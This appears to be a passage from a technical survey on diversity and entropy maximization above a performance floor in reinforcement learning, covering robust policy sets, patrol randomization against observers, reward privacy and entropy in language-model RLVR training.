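Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, describe each policy by the average of some observable features, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of features for a state and action, and $d_i(s,a)$ is the share of time that policy $i$ spends there, the policy's expected features are

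$$\psi_i = \sum_{s,a} d_i(s,a)\, \phi(s,a).$$

If every state-action pair has its own feature, which is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, $\psi_i$ is the occupancy measure of policy $i$. The diversity of the set is half the sum, over all its policies, of the squared distance from $\psi_i$ to its nearest neighbour. Using the nearest neighbour prevents two identical policies from scoring well just because both are far from a third.

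The derivative of this quantity serves as a reward, as in the Frank-Wolfe method for state entropy. If $j$ is the nearest neighbour of policy $i$, the diversity reward is

$$r_i(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot (\psi_i - \psi_j).$$

Suppose one policy keeps the two-state drone over East all the time and another keeps it over West 10 per cent of the time. With one feature for each half of the region, the second policy earns a diversity reward of 0.1 for an hour over West and −0.1 for an hour over East. If its share of time over West rose to 50 per cent, the rewards would be 0.5 and −0.5. The reward for being different therefore grows as the policies move apart, whereas the entropy reward for visiting a state shrinks as the agent visits it more.

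A second version of the reward multiplies this one by $1 - (\ell_i/\ell_0)^3$, where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and $\ell_0$ is a distance the designer chooses. Policies repel each other when they are closer than $\ell_0$ and attract each other when they are further apart. Zahavy and colleagues modelled this version on the Van der Waals forces between atoms.

The usual multiplier loop adjusts a separate multiplier on task reward for each policy except the first, which receives only task reward. The first policy's running average return is the estimate of $J^*$, so the floor rises as this policy improves during training. If the first policy gets stuck at 80 per cent of the true optimum, a floor with $\alpha = 0.9$ guarantees only 72 per cent of that optimum.

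All the policies share one neural network, which takes the policy's index as an input. The agent picks an index at random before each episode and follows that policy until the episode ends. In a simulated standing task with ten policies and $\alpha = 0.9$, a two-legged robot learned to stand on both legs, on either leg alone, with one leg lifted forward or backward, and with its legs spread.

### Why maximizing difference is harder than maximizing entropy

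Entropy is concave in the occupancy measure, but squared distance is convex, so a search that maximizes it can get stuck at a local maximum. Suppose two drones can patrol anywhere on a line between 0 and 10 kilometres from base. One stays at 4 and the other starts at 3. If the second drone only ever moves away from the first, it ends up at 0, 4 kilometres from the first. At 10 it would be 6 kilometres away, but to get there it would first have to move closer to the other drone.

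Convexity also makes a fixed weight on diversity a poor substitute for a floor. If the second policy of the two-state drone spends a share $w$ of its time over West, its return is $10(1-w)$ and its squared distance from the first policy is $2w^2$. With a weight $c$ on the squared distance, the total is

$$10(1-w) + 2c\,w^2,$$

which is always greatest at $w = 0$ or $w = 1$. The best policy jumps from East to West when $c$ passes 5, and no value of $c$ gives $w = 0.1$, the solution for a floor of 9. Zahavy and colleagues observed such jumps in the standing task. As they changed a fixed weight, the policies went abruptly from all diversity and no quality to the opposite, while DOMiNO's results changed smoothly with $\alpha$.

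DOMiNO avoids the jump by changing the multiplier during training. If the drone drifts too far west, the weight on task reward rises and pulls it back. Zahavy and colleagues have no proof that this converges for a convex diversity objective, so they rely on experiments. In most of their tests, the policies ended close to the chosen floor, and a lower $\alpha$ gave more diversity. In one walking task, lowering $\alpha$ did not always increase diversity, possibly because walking at half the usual reward is less stable and leaves fewer distinct gaits.

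*Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021), which predates DOMiNO, adds policies to the set one at a time. The first policy maximizes task reward and fixes $J^*$. Each later policy maximizes its difference from those already in the set, subject to the floor. Fixing $J^*$ first keeps the floor stable, but every new policy requires a separate training run, whereas DOMiNO trains all the policies together.

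### Switching the diversity reward on and off

SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning) came before both methods. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, train a second network, the discriminator, to guess from a visited state which policy the agent is following. For policy number $z$, the reward is

$$r(s,a) + \beta\, \mathbf{1}\big[J(\pi_z) \ge J^* - \varepsilon\big] \big(\ln q(z|s) - \ln p(z)\big),$$

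where $q(z|s)$ is the discriminator's probability for the correct number and $p(z)$ is the probability of guessing it blindly. With five policies, the bracket at the end is 0 when the discriminator can only guess and $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ when it is certain. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a policy receives this bonus only while its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. An ordinary soft actor-critic agent, trained beforehand, supplies $J^*$.

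The designer still has to choose the weight $\beta$. In the three-route example, suppose two policies both fly the first route and $\varepsilon$ is 1. If one switches to the second route, it loses 1 square kilometre of yield and gains a bonus of $\beta \ln 2$. It therefore switches only if $\beta$ is above 1.44, although the floor permits the second route for any $\beta$.

Zahavy and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a larger test that combined their own diversity reward with SMERL's switch. The weight that worked best for sets of ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes. They also note that a well-tuned SMERL solves the same constrained problem as DOMiNO and performs similarly.

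*DGPO* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) combines the problem with its reverse. It first maximizes return subject to a minimum difference between the policies. Once the return reaches a target set by the designer, it maximizes the difference while keeping the return at or above that target. Policies earn task reward only if they differ enough, and they earn an additional diversity reward when the return is above the target. The return can therefore be below the target early in training.

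Chen and colleagues chose this order because good solutions can be far apart. In one test, an agent starts in the middle of four landmarks and has to reach any one of them. DGPO found all four solutions, while SMERL never found more than one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SMERL searching for alternatives only around a solution it already has. When they removed DGPO's first stage in a related task with three agents, it also found only one solution. They left robustness to changes in the environment to later work.

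### Tests with altered robots and environments

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues tested robustness on three simulated robots. They trained five policies in the normal environment, then put an obstacle in the robot's way, pushed one of its joints or disabled some of its motors. They ran each policy once in the altered environment, then ran the policy with the highest return five more times.

Under all three kinds of disturbance, the SMERL set did at least as well as soft actor-critic with one policy or with five. Its advantage usually grew as the disturbance got stronger, until all methods failed. Adding the diversity reward to the task reward without the switch worked better than SMERL when the walking robot's motors failed, but was less consistent overall. These results come from three training runs per method.

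For one robot, Kumar and colleagues report the return of every policy under pushes of different strengths. The returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Force | Return of policy 5, the best without a push | Best return in the set | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −72 | 5 |
| 100 | −84 | −84 | 5 |
| 300 | −424 | −223 | 1 |
| 500 | −670 | −284 | 3 |
| 700 | −914 | −770 | 3 |
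| 900 | −1,283 | −1,238 | 2 |

At a force of 500, switching from policy 5 to policy 3 removes more than half of the loss. Policy 3 had the lowest return without a push, so an operator who kept only the best policy would have discarded it. However, the figures are noisy, since policy 3 scored −133 without a push and −88 with a force of 100, and the push is unlikely to have helped it.

The 2022 tests of DOMiNO used more trials and a better control. Zahavy and colleagues trained ten policies with $\alpha = 0.9$ on standing and walking tasks. They then altered the simulated robot or its physics in four ways, and in a fifth test they repeatedly disabled two joints. Each policy ran ten times in the altered environment, and the best one ran 40 more times. They repeated this for 20 training runs.

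The chosen policy did about as well as a single policy trained only on task reward when the changes were small, and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward when they were large. Even twice the reward can be little when both policies' returns have fallen sharply.

The control was a set of ten policies that all maximized task reward. It did no better than the single policy, because training produced nearly the same behaviour each time. DOMiNO's advantage therefore came from the differences between its policies, not from having ten chances to pick a good one.

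Another test used a two-legged walker with $\alpha = 0.7$. When Zahavy and colleagues changed its leg proportions, the diverse set lost performance more slowly than the comparison policies. The set also helped on ground with stumps and pits, though performance still dropped sharply. It made little difference on stairs.

### Real robots and the limits of local search

In *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*, Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues (2023) set separate reward floors for different aspects of a four-legged robot's behaviour. They trained the robot to reach a target within six seconds. Each policy had to earn at least 90 per cent of an expert's reward for reaching the target, 80 per cent for smooth and safe movement, and 70 per cent for style, such as facing the target. A single floor on the total reward would have let a policy make up for jerky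 movement with good style. The diversity reward gets its full weight only when the policy meets all three floors.

In simulation, some policies jumped onto a box in the robot's way and others walked around it. When the chosen distance $\ell_0$ between policies was small, they all took the shortest path, over the box. Cheng and colleagues then ran policies on a real Solo12 robot with a box 18 centimetres high. The robot went over the box or passed it on the left or right, depending on the policy. If the box were too high to climb, the policies that go around it should still work, but Cheng and colleagues did not compare the set with a single policy under changed conditions.

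Legged robots are a favourable case because small changes in movement lead gradually from one gait to another. In *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025), DOMiNO found much less variety on a robot arm. When the task was to press a button, all the policies in a set often used the same part of the arm, though that part could differ between training runs. In a maze, most policies took the same safe routes around the obstacles.

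A floor on average return doesn't by itself separate these solutions. An agent can toss a coin before each run to decide whether to pass the obstacle on the left or the right, and it will meet the floor whatever the coin's odds. But learning algorithms usually explore by making small changes to individual actions, and a path halfway between left and right hits the obstacle.

Braun and colleagues therefore search for whole trajectories first. An evolutionary algorithm varies smooth curves that describe the arm's movement from start to finish, to find a diverse set that meets the performance floor. These curves can't react to anything unexpected, so a second stage trains ordinary policies with DOMiNO's rewards. Half of each training batch comes from the best stored trajectories.

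This gave 1.5 times the diversity of the strongest competing method at a similar return, across four tasks with five or ten policies each. The second stage still needed a diversity reward, because without one the policies became alike again. The result shows that DOMiNO had missed good alternatives, but Braun and colleagues measured only diversity and return, so it doesn't show whether the added diversity helps after a change.

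Braun and colleagues also improved both return and diversity by estimating $J^*$ as the highest return that any policy had reached so far, instead of the first policy's current return. Initializing this estimate with the best return from the stored trajectories made the results worse. The floor was then high from the beginning, and training had to focus on the task before the policies had become different from one another.

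### Which changes a set can withstand

No set can protect against every change. The 2021 paper by Zahavy and colleagues considers an adversary who replaces the task reward with any weighted sum of the features, where the list of weights $w$ has length at most 1. The agent sees the new reward and picks its best policy, so the value of the set is

$$\min_{\|w\| \le 1} \; \max_i \; \psi_i \cdot w.$$

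They show that a single policy, the one with the shortest $\psi$, achieves the highest possible value. In the two-state drone example, the adversary can set the reward to −0.71 an hour over both halves. Every policy then receives −0.71 an hour, so having another policy available doesn't help. If each state has its own feature, the policy with the shortest $\psi$ is the one that spreads its visits most evenly.

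A set of near-optimal policies helps only against changes that leave at least one of its policies performing well. Kumar and colleagues define a class of such changes by requiring that the best policy for the changed environment achieve a return within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the original environment and produce the same trajectories in both.

Closing the drone's first route meets both conditions if $\varepsilon$ is 1. The best remaining policy flies the second route, which surveys 1 square kilometre less than the best route in the original environment and isn't affected by the landslide. Closing both routes fails the first condition, because the only route left surveys nothing. A headwind that slows the drone everywhere fails the second condition.

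Kumar and colleagues prove that the best policy for any environment in this class is near-optimal in the original one. Conversely, every deterministic near-optimal policy is the best one for some environment in the class. A set of all these policies would therefore include the best policy for every environment in the class. Their result linking this to SMERL's objective assumes that the set is large enough, and five policies are usually too few. Even the small grid in the work on Diverse Exploration had 64 different policies that wasted no steps.

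The theory also fits obstacles better than pushes or motor failures, because a push or a motor failure would change the trajectories of almost any policy. Kumar and colleagues include small disturbances of all three kinds in the class, but pushes and motor failures meet the conditions only approximately.

### Whether one high-entropy policy protects as well

A randomized policy puts some probability on alternatives, so a change that ruins one action doesn't ruin every run. For changes in reward, this protection has an exact form. Suppose an agent chooses among $n$ actions with probabilities $p_i$, and an adversary lowers the reward of action $i$ by $\Delta_i$, or raises it if $\Delta_i$ is negative. The adversary must keep the average of $e^{\Delta_i/\tau}$ over the actions at or below 1. Then

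$$\min_{\Delta} \sum_i p_i (r_i - \Delta_i) = \sum_i p_i r_i + \tau\big(H(p) - \ln n\big).$$

This follows from Gibbs' inequality, which implies that the adversary does the most damage by setting $\Delta_i = \tau \ln(n p_i)$, reducing the reward most for the actions the agent prefers. The right-hand side is reward plus an entropy bonus, apart from a constant, so the policy that maximizes it has the best worst-case reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) established an equivalence of this kind between maximum-entropy learning and robustness to changes in reward.

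In the example with three routes, a floor of 9 corresponds to a temperature $\tau$ of 4.55. Under the worst permitted change, a drone surveys 7.95 square kilometres on any of the three routes, so the maximum-entropy policy still achieves that much. A drone that always flies the first route could fall to almost 5. However, the designer chose only the floor, which determined $\tau$ and therefore the kind of change the policy is best suited to.

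This class does not include closing the first route altogether, because $e^{10/4.55}$ is already 9. It would include the closure if the adversary's limit were raised from 1 to 3.67. The same policy would still have the best worst case, but its guarantee would fall to 2 square kilometres.

A randomized policy and a set of policies respond differently to the closure. The maximum-entropy policy flies the second route 42 per cent of the time, so it averages 3.8 square kilometres per flight from the first flight after the closure. A drone with one policy for each of the first two routes may waste a flight on the closed one, but it can then survey 9 square kilometres on every flight.

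In a longer task, the same identity applies separately in each state, so action entropy protects against changes that make some actions in a state worse relative to others. The identity also applies if we replace actions with states and action probabilities with the share of time spent in each state. State-visitation entropy therefore protects against changes that make whole states worse, such as a flood that ruins a sector for a drone whichever action brought it there.

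Blocked roads and broken motors change the transitions as well as the rewards. The proof in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) extends the minimization to changes that depend on the next state. The resulting objective replaces the usual reward with its logarithm, and the usual action entropy with the joint entropy of the action and the next state. Results for this objective therefore don't automatically apply to an agent trained with the usual action-entropy bonus.

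*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* also proves, more generally, that for any set of possible reward functions, some reward has a maximum-entropy policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. The proof takes this robust policy $\pi^*$ and defines the new reward as $\ln \pi^*(a|s)$, so that maximizing reward plus entropy gives back $\pi^*$. This doesn't save any work, since the designer has to find $\pi^*$ first.

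The example by Zhang and colleagues, in which the entropy bonus drew the agent to the bad state, shows that such robustness can have a drawback. The bad state is the cautious choice if someone might change the rewards of individual actions, but the agent is worse off there if nothing changes.

The tests by Kumar and colleagues are relevant to this question because soft actor-critic is itself a maximum-entropy method. Its single policy lost performance faster than the SMERL set as the disturbances grew. In a simple navigation task, it took nearly the same straight path every time, while the SMERL policies took clearly different paths. Randomness in individual steps tends to cancel out along a path, as with the drone that tossed a coin every hour. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because nobody raised the single policy's entropy until its return fell to the same floor.

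### The price of a set

Training several policies requires more data or leaves less for each. With ten policies drawn at random, each controls a tenth of the episodes, although a shared network lets them learn from one another. SMERL also needs a previously trained agent to estimate $J^*$, and Cheng and colleagues train an expert for the same purpose. Training their whole set of policies took about three hours on one graphics card, with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel, so the extra training is practical where a fast simulator exists.

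Finding the right policy after a change can lose more reward, because the trials take place in the changed environment. For a push of 300 in the table above, the five policies average −528 in their trials, while policy 5 alone would get −424. Trying all five once loses 520 in total compared with running policy 5 five times. Each later run with policy 1 gains 201 over policy 5, so three runs after the trials are enough to make up for that loss.

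This calculation assumes that one trial is enough to identify the best policy. Zahavy and colleagues used 100 trials for their main results, but about 30 were enough to beat the single policy. Running many trials is easy in a simulator but risky with a drone that might crash. The agent also has to detect the change before it starts the trials.

Each policy earned at least $\alpha J^*$ in the original environment, but nothing ensures that any of them still will after the environment changes. At a force of 900, all five SMERL policies scored between −1,238 and −1,425, so switching between them gained almost nothing.

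## Unpredictability as protection against an observer

Paruchuri and colleagues introduced entropy maximization above a reward floor to protect a patrol from people who watch it. How well the entropy protects the patrol depends on what the observers already know and what they want to find out.

### The observer who asks questions

Paruchuri and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the drone's policy, from long observation or from spies, and always knows which state the drone is in. They also assume that the drone's operator knows nothing about what the adversary can do or hopes to gain. This adversary could predict every action of a deterministic policy. If the policy is randomized, the adversary still has to find out which action comes next, which Paruchuri and colleagues model as a series of yes-or-no questions.

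Each question is about one action, such as "Is it turning left?", and the adversary starts with the most likely. If the $n$ possible actions have probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_n$, the average number of questions is

$$\zeta = 1\,p_1 + 2\,p_2 + \dots + (n-1)\,p_{n-1} + (n-1)\,p_n.$$

The last action needs no question of its own, because it is the only one left after $n-1$ answers of "no".

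| Choice | Entropy (bits) | Questions about single actions | Questions about any group of actions | Chance that the first guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, 90/10 | 0.469 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Two actions, 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Four equally likely actions | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 25% |
| Eight equally likely actions | 3 | 4.375 | 3 | 12.5% |

The average number of questions can never be below the entropy. Suppose the adversary needs $\ell_i$ questions to identify action $i$. If someone answered by tossing a fair coin each time, the adversary would arrive at action $i$ with probability $2^{-\ell_i}$, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. Gibbs' inequality then gives

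$$\sum_i p_i \ell_i = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 2^{-\ell_i} \ge H(p).$$

If the adversary can ask about groups of actions, the best strategy uses a Huffman code and needs fewer than $H+1$ questions on average, as *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) explains. Paruchuri and colleagues say that their adversary follows Huffman's procedure, but their formula allows only questions about single actions. The formula therefore overestimates how many questions the adversary needs when there are many actions, though not by much for a drone with four directions.

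The 90/10 and 50/50 choices each take one question, although the entropy of the 50/50 choice is more than twice as high. The number of questions differs when someone reconstructs a whole flight afterwards and can ask about several hours at once. For a 100-hour flight, the best strategy takes between 46.9 and 47.9 questions on average if the drone makes the 90/10 choice every hour, and 100 if it makes the 50/50 choice. Asking about several hours at once doesn't help an adversary who has to know where the drone will go next.

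An adversary who can attack only once cares most about the chance that the first guess is right, and maximizing entropy doesn't minimize that chance. In the example with three routes that survey 10, 9 and 0 square kilometres, the maximum-entropy policy for a floor of 9 flies the first route 52 per cent of the time. Probabilities of 47.4, 47.4 and 5.3 per cent also meet the floor, and they reduce the adversary's best chance to 47.4 per cent. They also raise the average number of questions from 1.48 to 1.53, while entropy falls only from 1.253 to 1.245 bits. Entropy is therefore a good but inexact substitute for both measures in this example.

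On the ten simulated patrol problems from 2006, the adversary needed about 9 questions when the entropy was 8. Both figures are totals over the states, weighted by how often the drone visits them, so they don't describe a single choice. The number of questions rose with entropy even when the adversary was interested in only some states. An adversary with wrong probabilities for two actions in each state needed at least as many questions as one with the right probabilities, because they sometimes asked in the wrong order. Both needed the same number when the policy was uniform, since the order then makes no difference.

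These results come from applying the formula to computed policies. They confirm that entropy and the number of questions rise together, but they don't measure how much harm an adversary could do.

### Teams that have to act together

Randomizing is harder for a team, because each member's random choices can disrupt the others' plans. In the test problem of Paruchuri and colleagues, two drones that cannot communicate protect food convoys passing through a left and a right region. One region contains a landmine, and the drones don't know which. Each drone can use its sensor, which gives an unreliable hint, or shoot left or right. They destroy the mine only if both shoot at it at the same time. If one shoots left and the other right, they damage the road and lose a lot of reward.

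Finding the best joint policy for such a team is much harder than for one agent. The algorithm RDR, short for rolling down randomization, therefore changes one policy at a time:

1. Start from a deterministic joint policy with the highest return, or close to it.
2. Keep one drone's policy fixed. The other drone then faces a single-agent problem, whose state includes everything its partner may have seen and done.
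3. Randomize the other drone's policy with BRLP, giving up a set part of the permitted loss.
4. Exchange the drones' roles and repeat until the whole permitted loss is gone.

With a horizon of two steps and a floor of 50 per cent, the entropy was 1.53 after one round, 2.52 after two and 2.66 after eight. One round randomizes only one of the drones, which probably explains why the second round added so much. Eight rounds took five times as long as two but raised the entropy only slightly.

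With a horizon of three steps, the team reached an entropy of 1.06 at a floor of 90 per cent and 3.62 at a floor of 50 per cent. The single drones had reached the maximum entropy at the 50 per cent floor, but the team did not, partly because of the penalty for shooting in different directions. In one version of the problem, with a floor of 70 per cent, dividing this penalty by twelve raised the entropy from 1.87 to 2.53.

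Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, in *Increasing Security through Communication and Policy Randomization in Multiagent Systems*, let the agents communicate a limited amount. Suppose the best plan is for both drones to go left or both to go right, with equal probability. If each tosses its own coin, they go in different directions half the time. In the paper's solution, one agent chooses first and decides whether to use scarce bandwidth to tell the other. If it sends no message, the other agent must use the same probabilities whatever the first one chose. This condition involves products of unknowns, so the optimization problem is no longer convex. The method assumes that the observer can't read the messages.

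*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) raises the same difficulty for learning agents. It argues that maximizing action entropy is not good practice for cooperating agents under strict safety requirements, and favours rewarding them for novel observations instead.

### Hiding the path instead of the action

An attacker who wants to intercept a drone needs to know where it will be, not which command it will carry out. Savas and colleagues therefore let the observer ask about the next state. In the earlier example with the northern and southern routes, the observer needs an average of 1.5 questions to find the drone's first sector if the policy maximizes action entropy, and 1.67 if it maximizes path entropy, because the wind then adds more uncertainty about where the drone will be.

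Savas and colleagues compared the methods on the random 200-state MDP from their timing test, with eight possible successors per state. The agent had to reach a target state while avoiding three unsafe ones, and the best policy succeeded with probability 0.75. When the success probability had to be at least 0.5, an observer needed twice as many questions against the policy with maximum path entropy as against BRLP. The exact program for action entropy could not outperform the path-entropy policy either, because the program does not use randomness in the environment.

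This comparison favours path entropy because the questions are about the path, which is what maximising path entropy makes uncertain. The questions are also counted over the whole run, so a policy that takes longer to reach the target tends to score higher. Savas and colleagues allowed 200 expected steps but did not separate the effect of longer runs from the effect of less predictable steps.

In another test, the agent was given increasingly restrictive tasks in a grid, each with 33 expected steps. The observer needed far fewer questions once the agent had to visit three or four places in a fixed order on its way to the target, because the agent then only had time for a path close to an S shape. A demanding task can therefore make an agent predictable even if the agent uses all the randomness the task allows.

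### When some actions matter more than others

Entropy gives every action equal weight, even when an observer could gain more by predicting some actions than others. Suppose a drone can guard one of two depots each night, one holding 9 tonnes of food and the other 1 tonne. A raider who knows the policy but not tonight's choice picks a depot and takes everything unless the drone is there. If the drone maximizes entropy by tossing a fair coin, the raider goes to the large depot and takes 4.5 tonnes on average. If the drone guards the large depot 90 per cent of the time, the raider can expect only 0.9 tonnes from either depot. This reduces the expected loss to a fifth of what it was with the coin toss, even though the policy has less than half the entropy.

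A performance floor can produce the same policy. If the reward is the amount of food under guard, the 90/10 policy earns 8.2 tonnes a night, about 91 per cent of the maximum. Maximizing entropy with the floor set at 8.2 tonnes gives exactly 90/10. But the operator has to know what the raider wants in order to see that this is the right floor.

Stackelberg security games build this knowledge into the problem. The defender commits to a randomized strategy, and the attacker sees it and chooses the best response. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2009), in *Coordinating Randomized Policies for Increasing Security of Agent Systems*, present this approach alongside entropy maximization. They recommend entropy when nothing is known about the adversary and a game when the defender has a partial model. They illustrate the value of committing first with these payoffs, where the defender's comes first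 in each pair:

| | Attacker chooses A | Attacker chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender chooses 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender chooses 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the defender chooses 1, which is better for her whatever the attacker does. The attacker responds with A, and she gets 2. If she commits to choosing by a fair coin toss, the attacker expects 0.5 from A and 1 from B, so he chooses B and she expects 3.5. The fair coin has the greatest entropy, but it isn't her best commitment. If she commits to choosing 1 almost two-thirds of the time, the attacker still chooses B and she expects almost 3.67.

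Often the defender knows what several kinds of attacker want but not which kind she faces. Finding the best commitment is then NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2007), in *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries*, simplify the problem with a method called ASAP, which allows only probabilities that are multiples of $1/k$. They tested it on a guard who visits two out of three or four houses while up to 20 types of robber may be active. ASAP stayed close to the optimum wherever they could compute the optimum. Uniform randomization consistently earned the lowest reward of the four methods compared, although they had expected it to do reasonably well because high entropy had worked before. ASAP's probabilities didn't have to be very precise, since $k = 10$ gave at least 96 per cent of the reward for $k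 = 80$.

The uniform policy in this test had no performance floor and ignored the value of the houses. The result therefore shows how much a defender gains from knowing the payoffs, but not how a maximum-entropy policy with a well-chosen floor would have performed.

ARMOR, the practical system that grew out of this research, uses the game to schedule police checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport and dog patrols in its terminals. It considers factors including the importance of each target and how much an attacker loses by being caught. Paruchuri and colleagues reported in 2009 that the airport had used it since August 2007. ARMOR's core is DOBSS, an exact algorithm for games with several attacker types. In tests with two houses and 14 types of robber, DOBSS took less than a tenth of a second, while two older methods took about 1,000 seconds.

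### What a wrong model costs

The main argument for entropy is that it needs no model of the adversary, and a model can be wrong. Suppose the operator has confused the two depots, so that 90 per cent of the time the drone guards the one with 1 tonne. The raider then takes an average of 8.1 tonnes from the other, compared with 4.5 if a coin toss had decided which depot to guard. When the operator can't tell which depot is the large one, a coin toss minimises the average loss in the worst case.

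If the operator is right about the depots with probability $q$, however, the 90/10 policy loses $0.9q + 8.1(1-q)$ tonnes on average, which is less than the coin's 4.5 tonnes whenever $q$ is above one half. An operator who cares about the average loss should therefore use even a slightly informative guess, while one who must limit the worst case should keep using the coin.

### Leaks through correlations

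A patrol can have the right probabilities for every place and time and still be easy to predict. The two-state drone that chooses between East and West only at take-off is as likely to be over East in any given hour as the drone that chooses again every hour. But an observer who sees the first drone once knows where it will be for the rest of the flight, while seeing the second doesn't help the observer predict where it will be in later hours.

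*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two rangers, four areas, and three periods of the day. The desired probability of coverage varies by area and time, and a conventional algorithm achieves it by mixing three fixed patrol plans. A poacher who watches one area in the morning can always find an unguarded area in the afternoon. If rangers are in the watched area, they must be following one particular plan, which leaves two known areas unguarded in the afternoon. If they are not, they are following one of the other two plans, which both leave the same area unguarded.

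Such correlations are unavoidable when there are too few rangers to cover everything, because guarding one place leaves another unguarded. A defender who knew which areas the poacher watches could plan around them, but this is hard to find out, and a poacher could spread false information about it. Xu and colleagues therefore propose that the defender first solve the security game as if nobody saw the patrol in progress, which gives the best probability of coverage for each place and time. She then chooses the mixture of patrol plans that has the greatest entropy while matching these probabilities.

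This combines the two approaches. The payoffs determine how often to guard each place, and entropy is used only to decide what the payoffs leave open. If the poacher sees no patrols, the added randomness doesn't reduce the defender's payoff, because the coverage probabilities stay the same. Xu and colleagues report that in some of their experiments the defender did almost as well as if no information had leaked.

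The maximum-entropy mixture is hard to compute because the number of possible patrols grows very quickly. Xu and colleagues prove that finding it is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. They give polynomial-time algorithms for a fixed number of rangers and for air marshals on round trips, and faster approximate methods for other cases.

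### How random actions reveal the reward

An observer may want to learn what the agent values rather than predict its next action. A poacher, for example, could use the rangers' patrols to work out where the animals are. A maximum-entropy policy can reveal more about the agent's values to such an observer than a deterministic one.

Because the policy is exponential in the yields, an observer who knows the probabilities can recover the yields up to their scale and a constant. In the three-route example, the yields are 10, 9 and 0, and the probabilities are 52.2, 42.0 and 5.8 per cent. The logarithms of the probabilities differ by 0.22 between the first and second routes and by 1.98 between the second and third. These differences are in the ratio 1 to 9, the same as the differences between the yields. A drone that always flew the first route would reveal only that this route is the best.

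Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) prove a general version in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs*. Their observer uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that would explain the agent's behaviour. If the floor is above the return of the uniform policy and the observer knows the agent's occupancy measure, the recovered reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Assuming that the observer knows the occupancy measure is not much stronger than the 2006 assumption that the adversary knows the policy.

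In practice, the observer can manage with less. Chirra and colleagues gave the observer ten recorded runs in a network-security task, a grid world and a set of random MDPs. The best policy for the reward the observer inferred earned almost as much true reward as the optimal policy, even when the agent's floor was very low. Knowing the reward's structure could make the inference easier still. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this for rewards that are sparse or have low rank.

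Chirra and colleagues keep the performance floor, but their agent tries to mislead the observer by maximizing an "anti-reward" instead of entropy. The anti-reward is high where an optimal agent would rarely go. If it is 1 for the second and third routes and 0 for the first, and the floor is 9, the drone always flies the second route, and an observer wrongly concludes that this route is the best.

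This hides the reward but makes the drone's next flight completely predictable. In larger problems, too, the misinformation objective is linear in the occupancy measure, so with a single floor some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state. An operator who worries about ambushes needs randomness, while one who wants to hide the animals' location may need deception, and maximizing one doesn't provide the other.

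In the tests, the misinformation policies hid the reward much better than the maximum-entropy policies did. How well they hid it depended on the choice of anti-reward. With the better of two versions, the correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.03 in a grid with four rooms and 0.30 in the random MDPs; with the other, it was 0.22 and 0.67. Chirra and colleagues also tried two observers who knew about the deception and used only part of the agent's behaviour to infer the reward. Neither did better than the ordinary observer, but both used simple methods that Chirra and colleagues had devised, so a more capable observer might succeed.

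A designer who knows what to hide can also target that secret directly. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) maximizes the observer's uncertainty about a chosen secret state, given everything the observer has seen, under a constraint on the policy's value. This uncertainty is not a sum of terms from each step, so the method needs its own way to compute the gradient. In one test, a policy with memory left the observer more uncertain than one that used only the current state. The designer must specify the secret and what the observer can see, whereas the original entropy method requires neither.

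## Reward and variety in language-model training

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a complete answer is a path. Many developers train these models on mathematics and programming problems by rewarding correct answers. This usually makes the models' answers more accurate but less varied.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

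This training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can check the final number or run the code. The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, use it as follows:

1. Sample eight answers to the same problem.
2. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
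3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so if a correct answer includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

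The expected reward is the probability of a correct answer. It doesn't depend on how the model divides that probability among the correct answers, so the objective doesn't reward variety. *UpSkill* (2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "yes" in 70 per cent of cases. Ordinary training on examples teaches the model to say "yes" 70 per cent of the time, while GRPO pushes it towards always saying "yes".

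### Why entropy falls as reward rises

The formula for the greatest entropy $H^*(E)$ in the ten-action example also applies to a language model with $K$ correct answers and $M$ wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues use it to calculate how far the maximum falls when the expected reward rises from $c_1$ to $c_2$:

$$H^*(c_1) - H^*(c_2) = h(c_1) - h(c_2) + (c_2 - c_1)\log_2 \frac{M}{K}.$$

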